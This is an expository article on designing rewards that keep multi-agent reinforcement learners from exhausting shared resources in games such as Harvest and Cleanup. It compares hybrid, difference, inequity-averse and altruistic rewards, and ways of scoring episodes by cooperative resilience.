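# Learning reward functions that sustain shared resources in multi-agent reinforcement learning

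## Why do learning agents exhaust a shared resource?

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, pasture or groundwater basin, is a stock that many users can draw on, with each user's take leaving less for the others. A renewable resource regrows from what users leave, so taking a lot now reduces later yields. This can lead to the resource's collapse, which economists call the tragedy of the commons.

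In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever brought more reward. When several such programs share a simulated renewable resource and each is rewarded only for what it takes, they often destroy the resource and end up with less than they could have had. One remedy changes the reward but not the simulated world. Researchers score complete runs by how well the group fared, rank the runs, infer a reward function from the ranking, and train the programs on it. Whether this is a good remedy depends on what goes wrong under the ordinary reward. The programs overuse the resource partly because of their incentives and partly because of how they learn.

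### Agents, rewards and Markov games

An agent is a program that, at each time step, receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the environment. Most algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

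With several agents the usual model is a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of every next state once all the agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. In a partially observable game each agent also sees only its own portion of the state. Agent *i* learns a policy to maximise its expected discounted return from the starting state,

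$$\mathbb{E}\left[r^i_0+\gamma\, r^i_1+\gamma^2 r^i_2+\cdots\right],$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward it gets at step *t*. That reward can depend on the state and on what all the agents do, while agent *i* controls only its own actions.

In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) divides the learning algorithms into two families. Value-based methods estimate the return from each action and pick the best. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself in the direction that raises the return. Q-learning, the classic value-based method, keeps a table of estimates *Q(s, a)* of the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. DQN, the deep Q-network from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013),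 replaces the table with a neural network trained on random batches of stored experience. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a policy-gradient method whose clipped objective removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update. QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) is for teams that share one reward. It learns a value for each agent and a network that combines these into a team value, constrained so that raising an agent's value never lowers the team's.

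In studies of shared resources, agents mostly learn independently. Each runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards. It treats the other agents as part of the environment, as Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. This setup is simple and needs no central trainer, but the other agents are learning too, so the environment keeps changing for each agent. Under mild conditions, Q-learning provably converges for a single agent that sees the full state. Rashid and colleagues point out that independent Q-learning has no such guarantee, even with unlimited exploration, although it often works surprisingly well in practice.

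### A commons small enough to work by hand

Suppose *N* agents share a patch of apples. Each takes some, every apple left over becomes *g* apples, and the agents split the regrown apples equally. If one agent takes an extra apple, it gains 1 but the regrown crop shrinks by *g*, and the agent bears only its share of that loss, *g/N*. The agent's net gain is therefore 1 − *g/N*, while the group's is 1 − *g*. If *g* is below 1, the group gains nothing by leaving apples. If *g* is above *N*, even a perfectly selfish agent leaves them. If *g* is between 1 and *N*, taking the extra apple benefits the taker but leaves the group with fewer apples overall. This is a social dilemma, because each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so.

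Put in numbers: two agents, four apples, *g* = 1.5, and a choice between taking one apple and taking two.

| | The other takes one | The other takes two |
|---|---|---|
| **You take one** | 2.5 each | 1.75 for you, 2.75 for the other |
| **You take two** | 2.75 for you, 1.75 for the other | 2 each |

If both agents restrain themselves, two apples remain and grow to three, so each agent ends with 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If both grab, nothing remains and each has 2. If only one grabs, it ends with 2.75 and the other with 1.75. Each agent gets a quarter of an apple more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so two agents that each respond sensibly to the other end with 2 instead of 2.5. These payoffs satisfy all the inequalities by which Leibo and colleagues define a social dilemma. Mutual restraint is better for each agent than mutual grabbing or being exploited, and it yields a higher total than taking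 turns at exploiting each other (5 against 4.5). The definition also requires a motive to defect, either greed (2.75 is more than 2.5) or fear (2 is more than 1.75). Both are present here, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Under this formula, the gain from taking an extra apple also rises with the size of the group. With *g* still at 1.5 but twelve agents instead of two, an extra apple brings the taker 0.875 instead of 0.25, because the other eleven bear most of the loss. With one agent there is no dilemma, because the sole owner of a patch would lose half an apple by taking the extra one and so benefits from restraint.

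The same structure appears in models more realistic than the one with evenly split apples. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated a fishery with bio-economic equations in which next season's stock grows from the fish this season's boats leave. Each boat keeps its own catch, and everyone bears the loss of stock. They add a difficulty that the toy commons lacks. When agents see only their own past actions and rewards, their policies are uncorrelated, so they cannot arrange to take turns harvesting and will sometimes all harvest at once.

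### The commons game

The toy commons lasts one round and has no geography. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put both back. Their commons game, which later authors usually call Harvest, is a grid on which agents walk about and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1 to the agent that picks it up and nothing to anybody else. An empty apple site regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it:

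| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| More than 4 | 0.1 |

An apple regrows after about ten steps on average at a site in a dense cluster, and after about a hundred at a site with a single neighbour. An area with no apples left stays bare until the episode ends, after roughly 1,000 steps. The effect of eating an apple on future regrowth therefore depends heavily on where the apple is. Taking one of three apples around an empty site cuts that site's chance of regrowth to a fifth of what it was, and taking the last one cuts it to zero.

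Each agent sees 20 squares of the grid ahead and 10 to either side. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. Tagging does not directly change either agent's reward, but the tagged agent cannot harvest while it is out of the game, and the tagger loses the time it spent aiming.

The game has many variants, and their scores are not comparable. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used slower regrowth and replaced the time-out with a fine that takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) shrank the game to an 8 × 8 grid with 16 apples and two agents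 that can see the whole grid.

Nobody can write out the full game's payoffs, so Hughes and colleagues tested by experiment whether it is a social dilemma. They forced some agents to cooperate by barring them from picking apples in sparse areas, and left the others free. They then plotted what one more cooperator or one more defector would earn for each number of cooperators among the rest (a Schelling diagram). The curves had the shape of a social dilemma.

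Hughes and colleagues also name two reasons why such games are hard for learners. The first is collective action: a single agent that holds back changes little, so the group has to learn restraint together. The second is temporal credit assignment, or connecting an action with its much later consequences. Discounting makes this harder. Perolat and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so an apple lost 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an apple today, and one lost 500 steps from now counts for less than a hundredth. An agent that strips a cluster is rewarded at once, while the penalty is a lack of apples hundreds of steps later, which a dozen agents may have helped cause.

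### Four measures of how a group is doing

An agent's return measures success in a single-agent game, but it can be misleading in a group because one agent's return may rise while the shared resource is depleted. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four social metrics computed from whole episodes. Here, $R^i$ is agent *i*'s total reward in an episode of *T* steps with *N* agents.

Efficiency is the group's total harvest per step:

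$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right]$$

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$$

It equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount and falls to 1/*N* when one agent collects everything. In the toy commons, the outcome with one grabber scores 0.89. Mutual restraint and mutual grabbing both score 1, so equality alone cannot distinguish a healthy commons from one that all agents have depleted equally.

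Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right],\qquad t^i=\mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t>0\right]$$

A steady harvest through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500 on this metric, while heavy early harvesting that depletes the resource scores much lower. The metric depends only on when agents collect rewards, so a group that picked just three apples, all near the end, would score very well.

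Peace counts the agents that are not sitting out a time-out, averaged over the episode:

$$P=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT-\sum_i\sum_t I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

Here $I(o^i_t)$ is 1 when agent *i* is in time-out at step *t* and 0 otherwise. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides by *N*, which turns the count into a share between 0 and 1.

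### Collapse, and a recovery of a sort

Perolat and colleagues trained independent DQN agents on this game, each with its own small network. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible route. This is what the toy commons predicts for *N* = 1, and it shows that the algorithm can learn restraint when the learner benefits from it.

Groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents moved more or less at random, found apples by chance and left plenty uneaten. Efficiency was close to the highest it would ever be. In the second, the agents got good at finding apples, and the commons collapsed. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had acted at random. In a recorded episode from this period, the last apple was gone after about 500 steps.

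From around episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability rose again and ended slightly above their starting levels. The agents had learned to tag rivals with the beam rather than to hold back, and the peace metric fell steadily over the same period. At first they tagged rivals when apples were very scarce, and later when apples were plentiful too. Each tagged agent was out of the game for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting the patch at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

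They then studied exclusion directly by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others off, kept a healthy stock there and collected more reward than they did, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. In terms of the toy commons, the armed agent had reduced *N* to 1 inside its territory, so restraint there increased its own reward.

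The drawback was inequality. On maps with walled regions that each had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. When one region also had more apples than the others, the other agents never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage. Late in training, with twelve agents, each agent earned more by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium everyone tags. But the average return was highest when seven of the agents did not tag.

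Even this kind of recovery may not be reliable. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten independent DQN agents in a version of Harvest with a working beam, and repeated the training ten times. The average return per agent peaked near 67 early on and then fell to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, and neither recovered. Their map and the agents' field of view both differ from those of 2017, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. They also describe the 2017 recovery as the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint, and the evidence from the beam supports them. The choice of algorithm seems to matter too, since Caftory and colleagues found that their DQN agents recovered from the collapse but their PPO agents did not. Newer and far larger models still have the problem, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that none of the current frontier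 models fully resolves a related harvest dilemma.

All of these DQN and PPO agents were doing what they were rewarded for, which suggests changing the reward. This is easy in the toy commons. If each agent's reward is the group's total harvest, grabbing reduces that reward by half an apple, and even an equal mix of its own harvest and the group's is enough to favour restraint. Finding a reward that makes restraint worth learning is harder in the commons game, because the true loss from picking an apple depends on the neighbouring apples, how much of the episode remains and what the other agents do next, most of which the agent picking it cannot see.

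## How do hand-designed individual, collective and mixed rewards compare?

An individual reward counts only the apples an agent picks itself. A team reward gives every agent the sum of all the agents' individual rewards. Most hand-designed rewards mix these two or add a correction to one of them. For the toy commons, simple arithmetic shows how each design changes the incentive to grab apples. Simulations then show how much of that effect remains when agents learn by trial and error.

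### Mixing an agent's own reward with the team's

The simplest hybrid reward is a weighted average. If $r^i$ is agent *i*'s individual reward and α is a weight between 0 and 1, the agent receives

$$(1-\alpha)\,r^i+\alpha\sum_j r^j .$$

This is the individual reward when α = 0 and the team reward when α = 1. The team total includes the agent's own reward, so the formula equals $r^i+\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}r^j$, where α is how much another agent's apple counts relative to one of the agent's own.

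In the toy commons, with *N* agents and a regrowth factor of *g*, an extra apple changes the agent's own reward by 1 − *g/N* and the team total by 1 − *g*. Restraint pays when the weighted sum of these two changes is negative:

$$(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{g}{N}\right)+\alpha\,(1-g)<0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha>\frac{N-g}{g\,(N-1)} .$$

With *g* = 1.5, the threshold is 1/3 for two agents, 0.58 for five and 0.63 for ten, approaching 1/*g* = 0.67 as the group grows. Larger groups need more weight on the team because each agent bears less of the loss it causes. Lower regrowth also raises the threshold. At *g* = 1.1, where restraint gains the group very little, ten agents need a weight of 0.90. Above the threshold, holding back is better for an agent whatever the others do, because one apple's effect in the toy commons does not depend on their choices.

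Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, study the same problem with agents that agree in advance to keep a share *s* of their rewards and split the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which cooperation is still worthwhile. At *s* = 1/*N*, every agent gets an equal share of the total, which is a team reward up to scale. In a public goods game, where a common fund multiplies contributions by *k* and divides the result among *n* players, full cooperation requires *s* below *k/n*. Leaving an apple in the toy commons is such a contribution, with *k* = *g*, so two agents can keep up to 75% of their rewards but ten agents only 15%. These thresholds are equivalent to the earlier ones, because keeping a share *s* corresponds to a weight of α = (1 − *s*)/((*N* − 1)*s*).

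Grid worlds have no such formula, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. They used three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments, including a version of Commons Harvest with six apple patches and seven agents. They first trained independent PPO agents on individual rewards and added one agent at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs, while groups of five to seven stripped the map. (The toy commons would break down at the same size if *g* were between four and five.)

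They lowered *s* step by step, starting from these selfish policies because a share that makes selfish agents cooperate probably works from easier starting points too. In one of their two seven-agent games, the group return averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 when they kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. Keeping less than that brought no further gain. At 29%, another agent's apple counts about 0.4 times as much as one's own, well below the equal weight of a full team reward. Most of the improvement came between 33% and 29%, so a designer who puts slightly too little weight on others' rewards may see little benefit.

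*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, allows a different transfer rate for every pair of players. In both of its three-player Prisoner's Dilemmas, players who share equally can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. Setting a separate rate for each pair raises this to 3/4 in the cyclical version but brings no improvement in the symmetrical one.

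### Why the team reward is hard to learn from

A full team reward removes the dilemma from the toy commons for any group size, as long as *g* is above 1. But each agent's reward then also depends on what all the others do. Suppose every other agent takes one or two apples at random, with equal probability. At *g* = 1.5, an agent's own extra apple changes the team reward by 0.5, while the others' choices add noise with a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{N-1}$. This is 0.25 with two agents, 0.75 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred. The number of rounds an agent needs to detect its own effect grows with the square of this standard deviation, so it is proportional to *N* − 1.

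Lowering α does not make the effect of an extra apple easier to distinguish from the noise. With ten agents, going from α = 1 to α = 0.8 shrinks the effect from 0.5 to 0.23, but the noise falls only from 0.75 to about 0.65. The argument for keeping some individual reward is that in a grid world, unlike in the toy commons, agents first have to learn to walk to an apple and pick it up, and they receive an individual reward as soon as they do.

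Hughes and colleagues call this noise the spurious reward problem and give it as one reason not to train agents on the group's total reward. They note that it gets worse with more agents, and argue that agents trained on this total fit their behaviour to their particular partners. Willis and colleagues mention a related failure, the "lazy" agent, which collects the team reward while others do the work.

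*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) distinguishes two properties of a reward. A reward is *factored* if any change in an agent's behaviour that raises its own reward also raises the group's outcome, with everything else held fixed. It is *learnable* to the extent that it varies with the agent's own behaviour and not with other agents' behaviour. A team reward is perfectly factored but often poorly learnable, while a reward that depends only on the agent's own action is perfectly learnable but usually not factored. In general, no reward is both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. For example, if the group's outcome is the product of two agents' numbers, an agent cannot tell from its own number alone whether to raise or lower it, because that depends on the sign of the other agent's number.

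Their compromise is the difference reward, which they called "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film:

$$D^i=G(z)-G(z_{-i}).$$

*z* is the record of what all the agents did, *G* is the group's score, and $z_{-i}$ is the same record with agent *i*'s part replaced by a fixed default, such as doing nothing. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so any change in its actions that raises $D^i$ also raises *G*. In the toy commons, with "take no apples" as the default, the difference reward is (1 − *g*) times the number of apples the agent takes. An extra apple lowers the agent's reward by 0.5, as it does under the team reward, but the other agents' choices no longer affect that reward.

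### The bar experiment

Wolpert and Tumer compared these rewards on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle about crowding. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors is worth $x\,e^{-x/6}$ to the group, which is highest at six visitors. The bar therefore has four times as many customers as it can comfortably serve. The group does best when six agents attend on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all attend on the seventh. By the formula, this is worth about 13.2 a week, while spreading the agents evenly is worth about 3.1.

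Each agent used a primitive learning algorithm that kept a running estimate of the reward for each night and favoured the nights with higher estimates. Wolpert and Tumer averaged the results over 50 runs. When visitors split the value of their night, the group did very badly and got worse as the agents learned. On a night with $x$ visitors, each visitor's share is $e^{-x/6}$. This share is always larger on an emptier night, so agents have an incentive to spread out until every night is overcrowded.

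The agents took 6,500 weeks to find the best arrangement with the team reward, and found it more than thirty times faster with the difference reward. In that arrangement, an agent in the crowd of 132 had no reason to switch nights, since a seventh visitor lowers the value of a good night by about 0.03. In an easier version where only one night counted, the agents took 1,250 weeks with the team reward, five times as long as with the difference reward. The team reward also did worse as the number of agents grew, while the difference reward was affected far less.

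The bar suits difference rewards unusually well because a visit affects only that night. Wolpert and Tumer's proof of alignment requires the default to replace everything the agent's action affects, including later effects on other agents. In the commons game, eating an apple changes regrowth around it for the rest of the episode, which changes where the other agents go. To find the outcome without that agent, a designer would have to rerun the simulation or guess what the agent had influenced. Wolpert and Tumer built a second version of the bar, with agents that must copy a leader's choice, to show that bad guesses lead to bad group results. They then introduced a procedure that corrects the guesses while the system runs.

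### Why potential-based shaping cannot remove the dilemma

Another common remedy for slow learning is reward shaping, which adds bonuses for promising intermediate steps. A careless bonus can change which behaviour is best, so designers often use potential-based shaping, which provably does not. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, such as the number of apples still standing, and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward whenever the state changes from *s* to *s′*. Over an episode of *T* steps nearly all these bonuses cancel:

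$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This is the same whatever the agents do, so an agent's best reply to the others stays its best reply. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that the shaped game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original game. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.)

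This guarantee is a drawback in a social dilemma, where the designer wants to change the equilibrium. Mutual grabbing is the only equilibrium of the toy commons under individual rewards. If a designer used shaping to reward agents for apples left standing, the formula would cancel the bonus by the end of the episode, and grabbing would still give each agent a higher return than restraint. Shaping can speed up learning, and in a game with several equilibria it may lead agents to a better one. But it cannot make restraint more rewarding than grabbing if it wasn't already. Hybrid and difference rewards can, because they change the agents' returns.

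### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues changed the returns with a term from behavioural economics. Each agent loses reward when it is behind the others and also when it is ahead of them:

$$u^i=r^i-\frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r^j-r^i,0)-\frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r^i-r^j,0).$$

They describe the two penalties loosely as envy, with weight *a*, and guilt, with weight *b*. In the two-agent toy commons, an agent that grabs while the other holds back gains a quarter of an apple but ends up one apple ahead of the other. Guilt makes grabbing unprofitable once *b* exceeds 0.25. For *N* agents the threshold is 1 − *g/N*, or 0.85 for ten agents.

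Inequity aversion leaves mutual grabbing stable, whereas the mixture rules it out at any α above 1/3. If the other agent grabs, an agent that holds back gets less than it would by grabbing and less than the other agent, so grabbing remains its best reply at any values of *a* and *b*. Two inequity-averse agents can therefore settle on mutual restraint or mutual grabbing, depending on where they start.

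In a grid world, agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older rewards count for less, and let every agent see everyone's total. They trained groups of five agents with A3C, a policy-gradient method, on Harvest and Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans up waste, which earns no reward.

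Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, but helped only slightly in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues' explanation is that guilt can sustain cooperation if several agents already cooperate early in training, as they do in Cleanup but not in Harvest. This fits the toy calculation. Envy helped much more in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined others that got ahead. The fines discouraged overharvesting, but the group lost a great deal of reward to them.

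Both penalties arrive soon after an agent gets ahead, long before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that inequity aversion works partly by easing temporal credit assignment.

Inequity aversion compares agents' incomes without considering how they earned them, so it treats an agent that keeps the apples growing the same as a free-rider with equal income. To address this, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied each other agent's reward by an estimate of that agent's impact, meaning how different the current state would be without it. They reported 39% more total reward than plain inequity aversion in Harvest and 54% more in Cleanup. The idea is close to a difference reward, but their impact measure is only the size of a change, so an agent that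 ruins a patch can score as high as one that preserves it.

### Combining altruism and fairness

A sum of rewards takes no account of who gets them, and a penalty on inequality takes no account of whether everyone is equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined the two concerns. (The paper carries a 2022 conference date but appeared online in July 2026.) For two agents their formula is

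$$u=\left(w\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-w)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where *R* is an agent's discounted return from the current step onwards and *w* is the weight on its own. With ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum. As ρ falls, the poorer agent's return counts for more, until in the limit only the poorer agent counts.

They compared this design with individual rewards, the team average and inequity aversion, training pairs of agents with the policy-gradient algorithm A2C. They ran ten trials per method in a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Agents trained with their design collected 0.31 apples per step, compared with 0.18 for the team average, 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for individual rewards. With their design, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten trials. Under the individual and team-average rewards, one agent cleaned and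 the other ate in every trial.

In Harvest the order was similar:

| Reward | Apples per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Team average | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Individual | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The Harvest evidence is weak because Wei and colleagues trained every method with the same random seed and used only that one. The gain also seems to come more from altruism than from fairness. They set *w* to 0.3, so when two agents have equal returns, each values an apple the other collects more than twice as much as one it collects itself. Lowering *w* removed the late drop in performance in Harvest. In groups of five, changing ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 only partly prevented the drop.

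### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

The hybrid, inequity-averse and altruistic agents described above need to know the other agents' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. If all agents have the same reward function, this can approximate their true rewards.

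Mohamed and colleagues used the estimate either to add a social term to the agent's reward or to change how strongly each action counted when the agent updated its policy. Under the policy-update method, an action gains credit when the other agents then do better than expected and loses credit when they do worse. They say that an agent that strips a patch comes to assign a lower value to the other agents' positions, which reduces the credit for stripping it.

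They tested several social terms on Commons Harvest with seven PPO agents that could see the whole map. The benevolent term adds a multiple of the others' average running total to the agent's own reward, much like the mixture formula. Social value orientation uses an angle to fix the balance between the agent's own running total and the others' average. The control rescales an agent's own reward and ignores everyone else. They tuned each method on a few runs and then trained it afresh on eight new ones:

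| Reward | Group return | Poorest agent's return | Average step at which agents ate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 211 | 27.9 | 46 |
| Own reward rescaled (control) | 302 | 31.2 | 108 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 195 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 744 | 3.2 | 349 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards in the policy update | 416 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 88 |
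| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards | 271 | 0.3 | 77 |

Adding the others' true rewards tripled the harvest, as the toy commons suggested it might. But under the benevolent term, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples and the poorest got almost nothing. A sum of rewards doesn't penalize this, because it is the same however the agents divide the apples. Using estimated rewards instead of true ones reduced the harvest but left the poorest agent somewhat better off, though still far worse off than under individual rewards.

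The control, which rescaled an agent's own reward, raised the group return by 91. That is nearly half of what the self-referenced benevolent agents gained, and its uncertainty range overlaps with theirs. The control also left the poorest agent better off than any social term did. Some of the benevolent agents' improvement may therefore come from the size of the reward rather than from concern for others.

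Inequity aversion failed badly here with true rewards, although it had improved Harvest in 2018. Its average return of −1,935 comes from agents fining one another, since apples cannot make a return negative. Results varied so much between runs that the confidence interval is more than 1,935 wide. Of the methods with a social term that Mohamed and colleagues tested with nine agents, all but one collapsed in Commons Harvest.

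The results were different in Cleanup. Inequity aversion with estimated rewards produced 1,353 apples, divided almost equally among five agents, when each agent also counted what it expected the others to earn soon. Without that addition, an agent that has just cleaned looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. The benevolent term with true rewards produced 1,530 apples but left the poorest agent with none. Mohamed and colleagues also tried a case where two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did, which made estimates based on an agent's own reward wrong. Agents using these estimates still shared more evenly than agents given the true rewards, but the two that valued apples more did not get a larger share.

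### What the designer still has to choose

With each of these formulas, the designer still has to choose the social term and its weight. The weight can be calculated exactly for the toy commons because *g* and *N* are fixed numbers, but for the grid worlds researchers had to search for it. Willis and colleagues used nine ratios between an agent's own reward and another's. Hughes and colleagues swept over both penalties and got their best results with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.05. Wei and colleagues used ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup but 0.6 in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their weights separately for each game and group size, with 40 candidate settings in Commons Harvest and 108 in five-agent Cleanup.

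The settings that such a search selects depend on how it measures success. Mohamed and colleagues selected settings once by total return and once by Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing. In five-agent Cleanup, the two criteria led to different settings for 5 of 21 methods. Designers who tune a social term therefore already score whole runs by how well the group did, but they use the score only to choose numbers for a formula they wrote in advance.

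## How can a whole episode be scored for collective well-being?

Ranking episodes by how well the group fared requires a score for each one. The score defines what "better for the group" means, so any flaw in it carries over to a reward inferred from the ranking. For instance, if the score counts the apples left on the trees but not the apples eaten, the top-ranked episodes may be ones in which the agents eat little or nothing.

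*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* ranks episodes by cooperative resilience, a measure that Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. They define it as the ability of a group of people, machines or both to anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from disruptions that endanger its joint welfare, and to transform in response. Researchers run the group with and without a disruption, such as the sudden removal of apples, and measure how much of its undisturbed well-being the group keeps. One reason to test groups this way is that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulations often fail under real-world uncertainty, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) note in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent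 Reinforcement Learning*.

### Choosing the indicators

The score starts from several indicators, which are measures of well-being that researchers track at every step. The choice has changed from study to study. The table compares the 2024 and 2026 papers with Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*:

| Indicator | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
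|---|---|---|---|
| Apples left | Yes, per agent | Yes | Yes |
| Trees left | Yes, per agent | Yes | No |
| Apples eaten so far | No | No | Yes, one curve for each agent |
| Equality of consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hunger, or time between apples | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The formula divides an indicator's value in the disturbed run by its value in the undisturbed run, so higher values must mean better outcomes. For inequality and hunger, higher is worse. If hunger doubles after a disruption and its scale hasn't been reversed, the ratio is 2 and the score rises even though the agents are worse off. The 2024 paper states the rule explicitly, and the 2025 paper follows it by measuring equality and "satiation". The 2026 paper lists a Gini index of inequality and a hunger index, both of which need reversing before they go into the formula.

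The score also depends on how researchers convert the Gini coefficient, which rises with inequality, into a measure of equality. Suppose a disruption doubles the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2. If equality is defined as one minus the Gini, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, or to 89% of its original value. If it is defined as the reciprocal of the Gini, it falls from 10 to 5, or to 50%. The same change in how the apples are divided therefore looks far more serious with the reciprocal.

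Leaving out an indicator can even reverse a ranking. Here are two invented episodes, with a score for each indicator and the combined score, which is a harmonic mean:

| Episode | Apples eaten | Apples left | Equality | Satiation | Combined, without apples eaten | Combined, with apples eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Productive | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

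If the score omitted the number of apples eaten, a learned reward would have to rank the cautious episode higher than the other, whereas including that number would push the reward towards encouraging agents to eat more.

The 2026 paper gives each agent its own consumption curve, which protects the poorest agent because one agent that eats little pulls the harmonic mean down. Using separate curves may also give consumption more weight as groups grow. If each curve enters the mean separately, consumption supplies two of the five scores for two agents and four of the seven for four agents.

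### From two curves to one score

For each indicator, researchers now have two curves, *I*(*t*) from the disturbed run and *I*₀(*t*) from the undisturbed one. They mark three moments: the disruption at $t_d$, the low point at $t_f$, and the end of the recovery period at $t_r$, which is usually the end of the episode. The 2024 method then compares the areas under the two curves, separately for the failure phase and the recovery phase:

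$$F=\frac{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} I(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_d}^{t_f} I_0(t)\,dt},\qquad G=\frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} I(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r} I_0(t)\,dt}.$$

*F* is the share of its undisturbed level that the group kept while things were getting worse, and *G* is the share it kept afterwards. The indicator's score weights each phase by its length and counts every step before the disruption as 1:

$$\rho_k=\frac{t_d+F\,(t_f-t_d)+G\,(t_r-t_f)}{t_r}.$$

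Suppose someone removes apples at step 500, the stock reaches its low point at step 600, and the episode ends at step 1,000. The stock averages half its undisturbed level during the failure phase and three quarters of it during the recovery. The score is

$$\frac{500+0.5\times 100+0.75\times 400}{1000}=0.85.$$

A run that matches its undisturbed curve scores 1, and a run that does better scores above 1.

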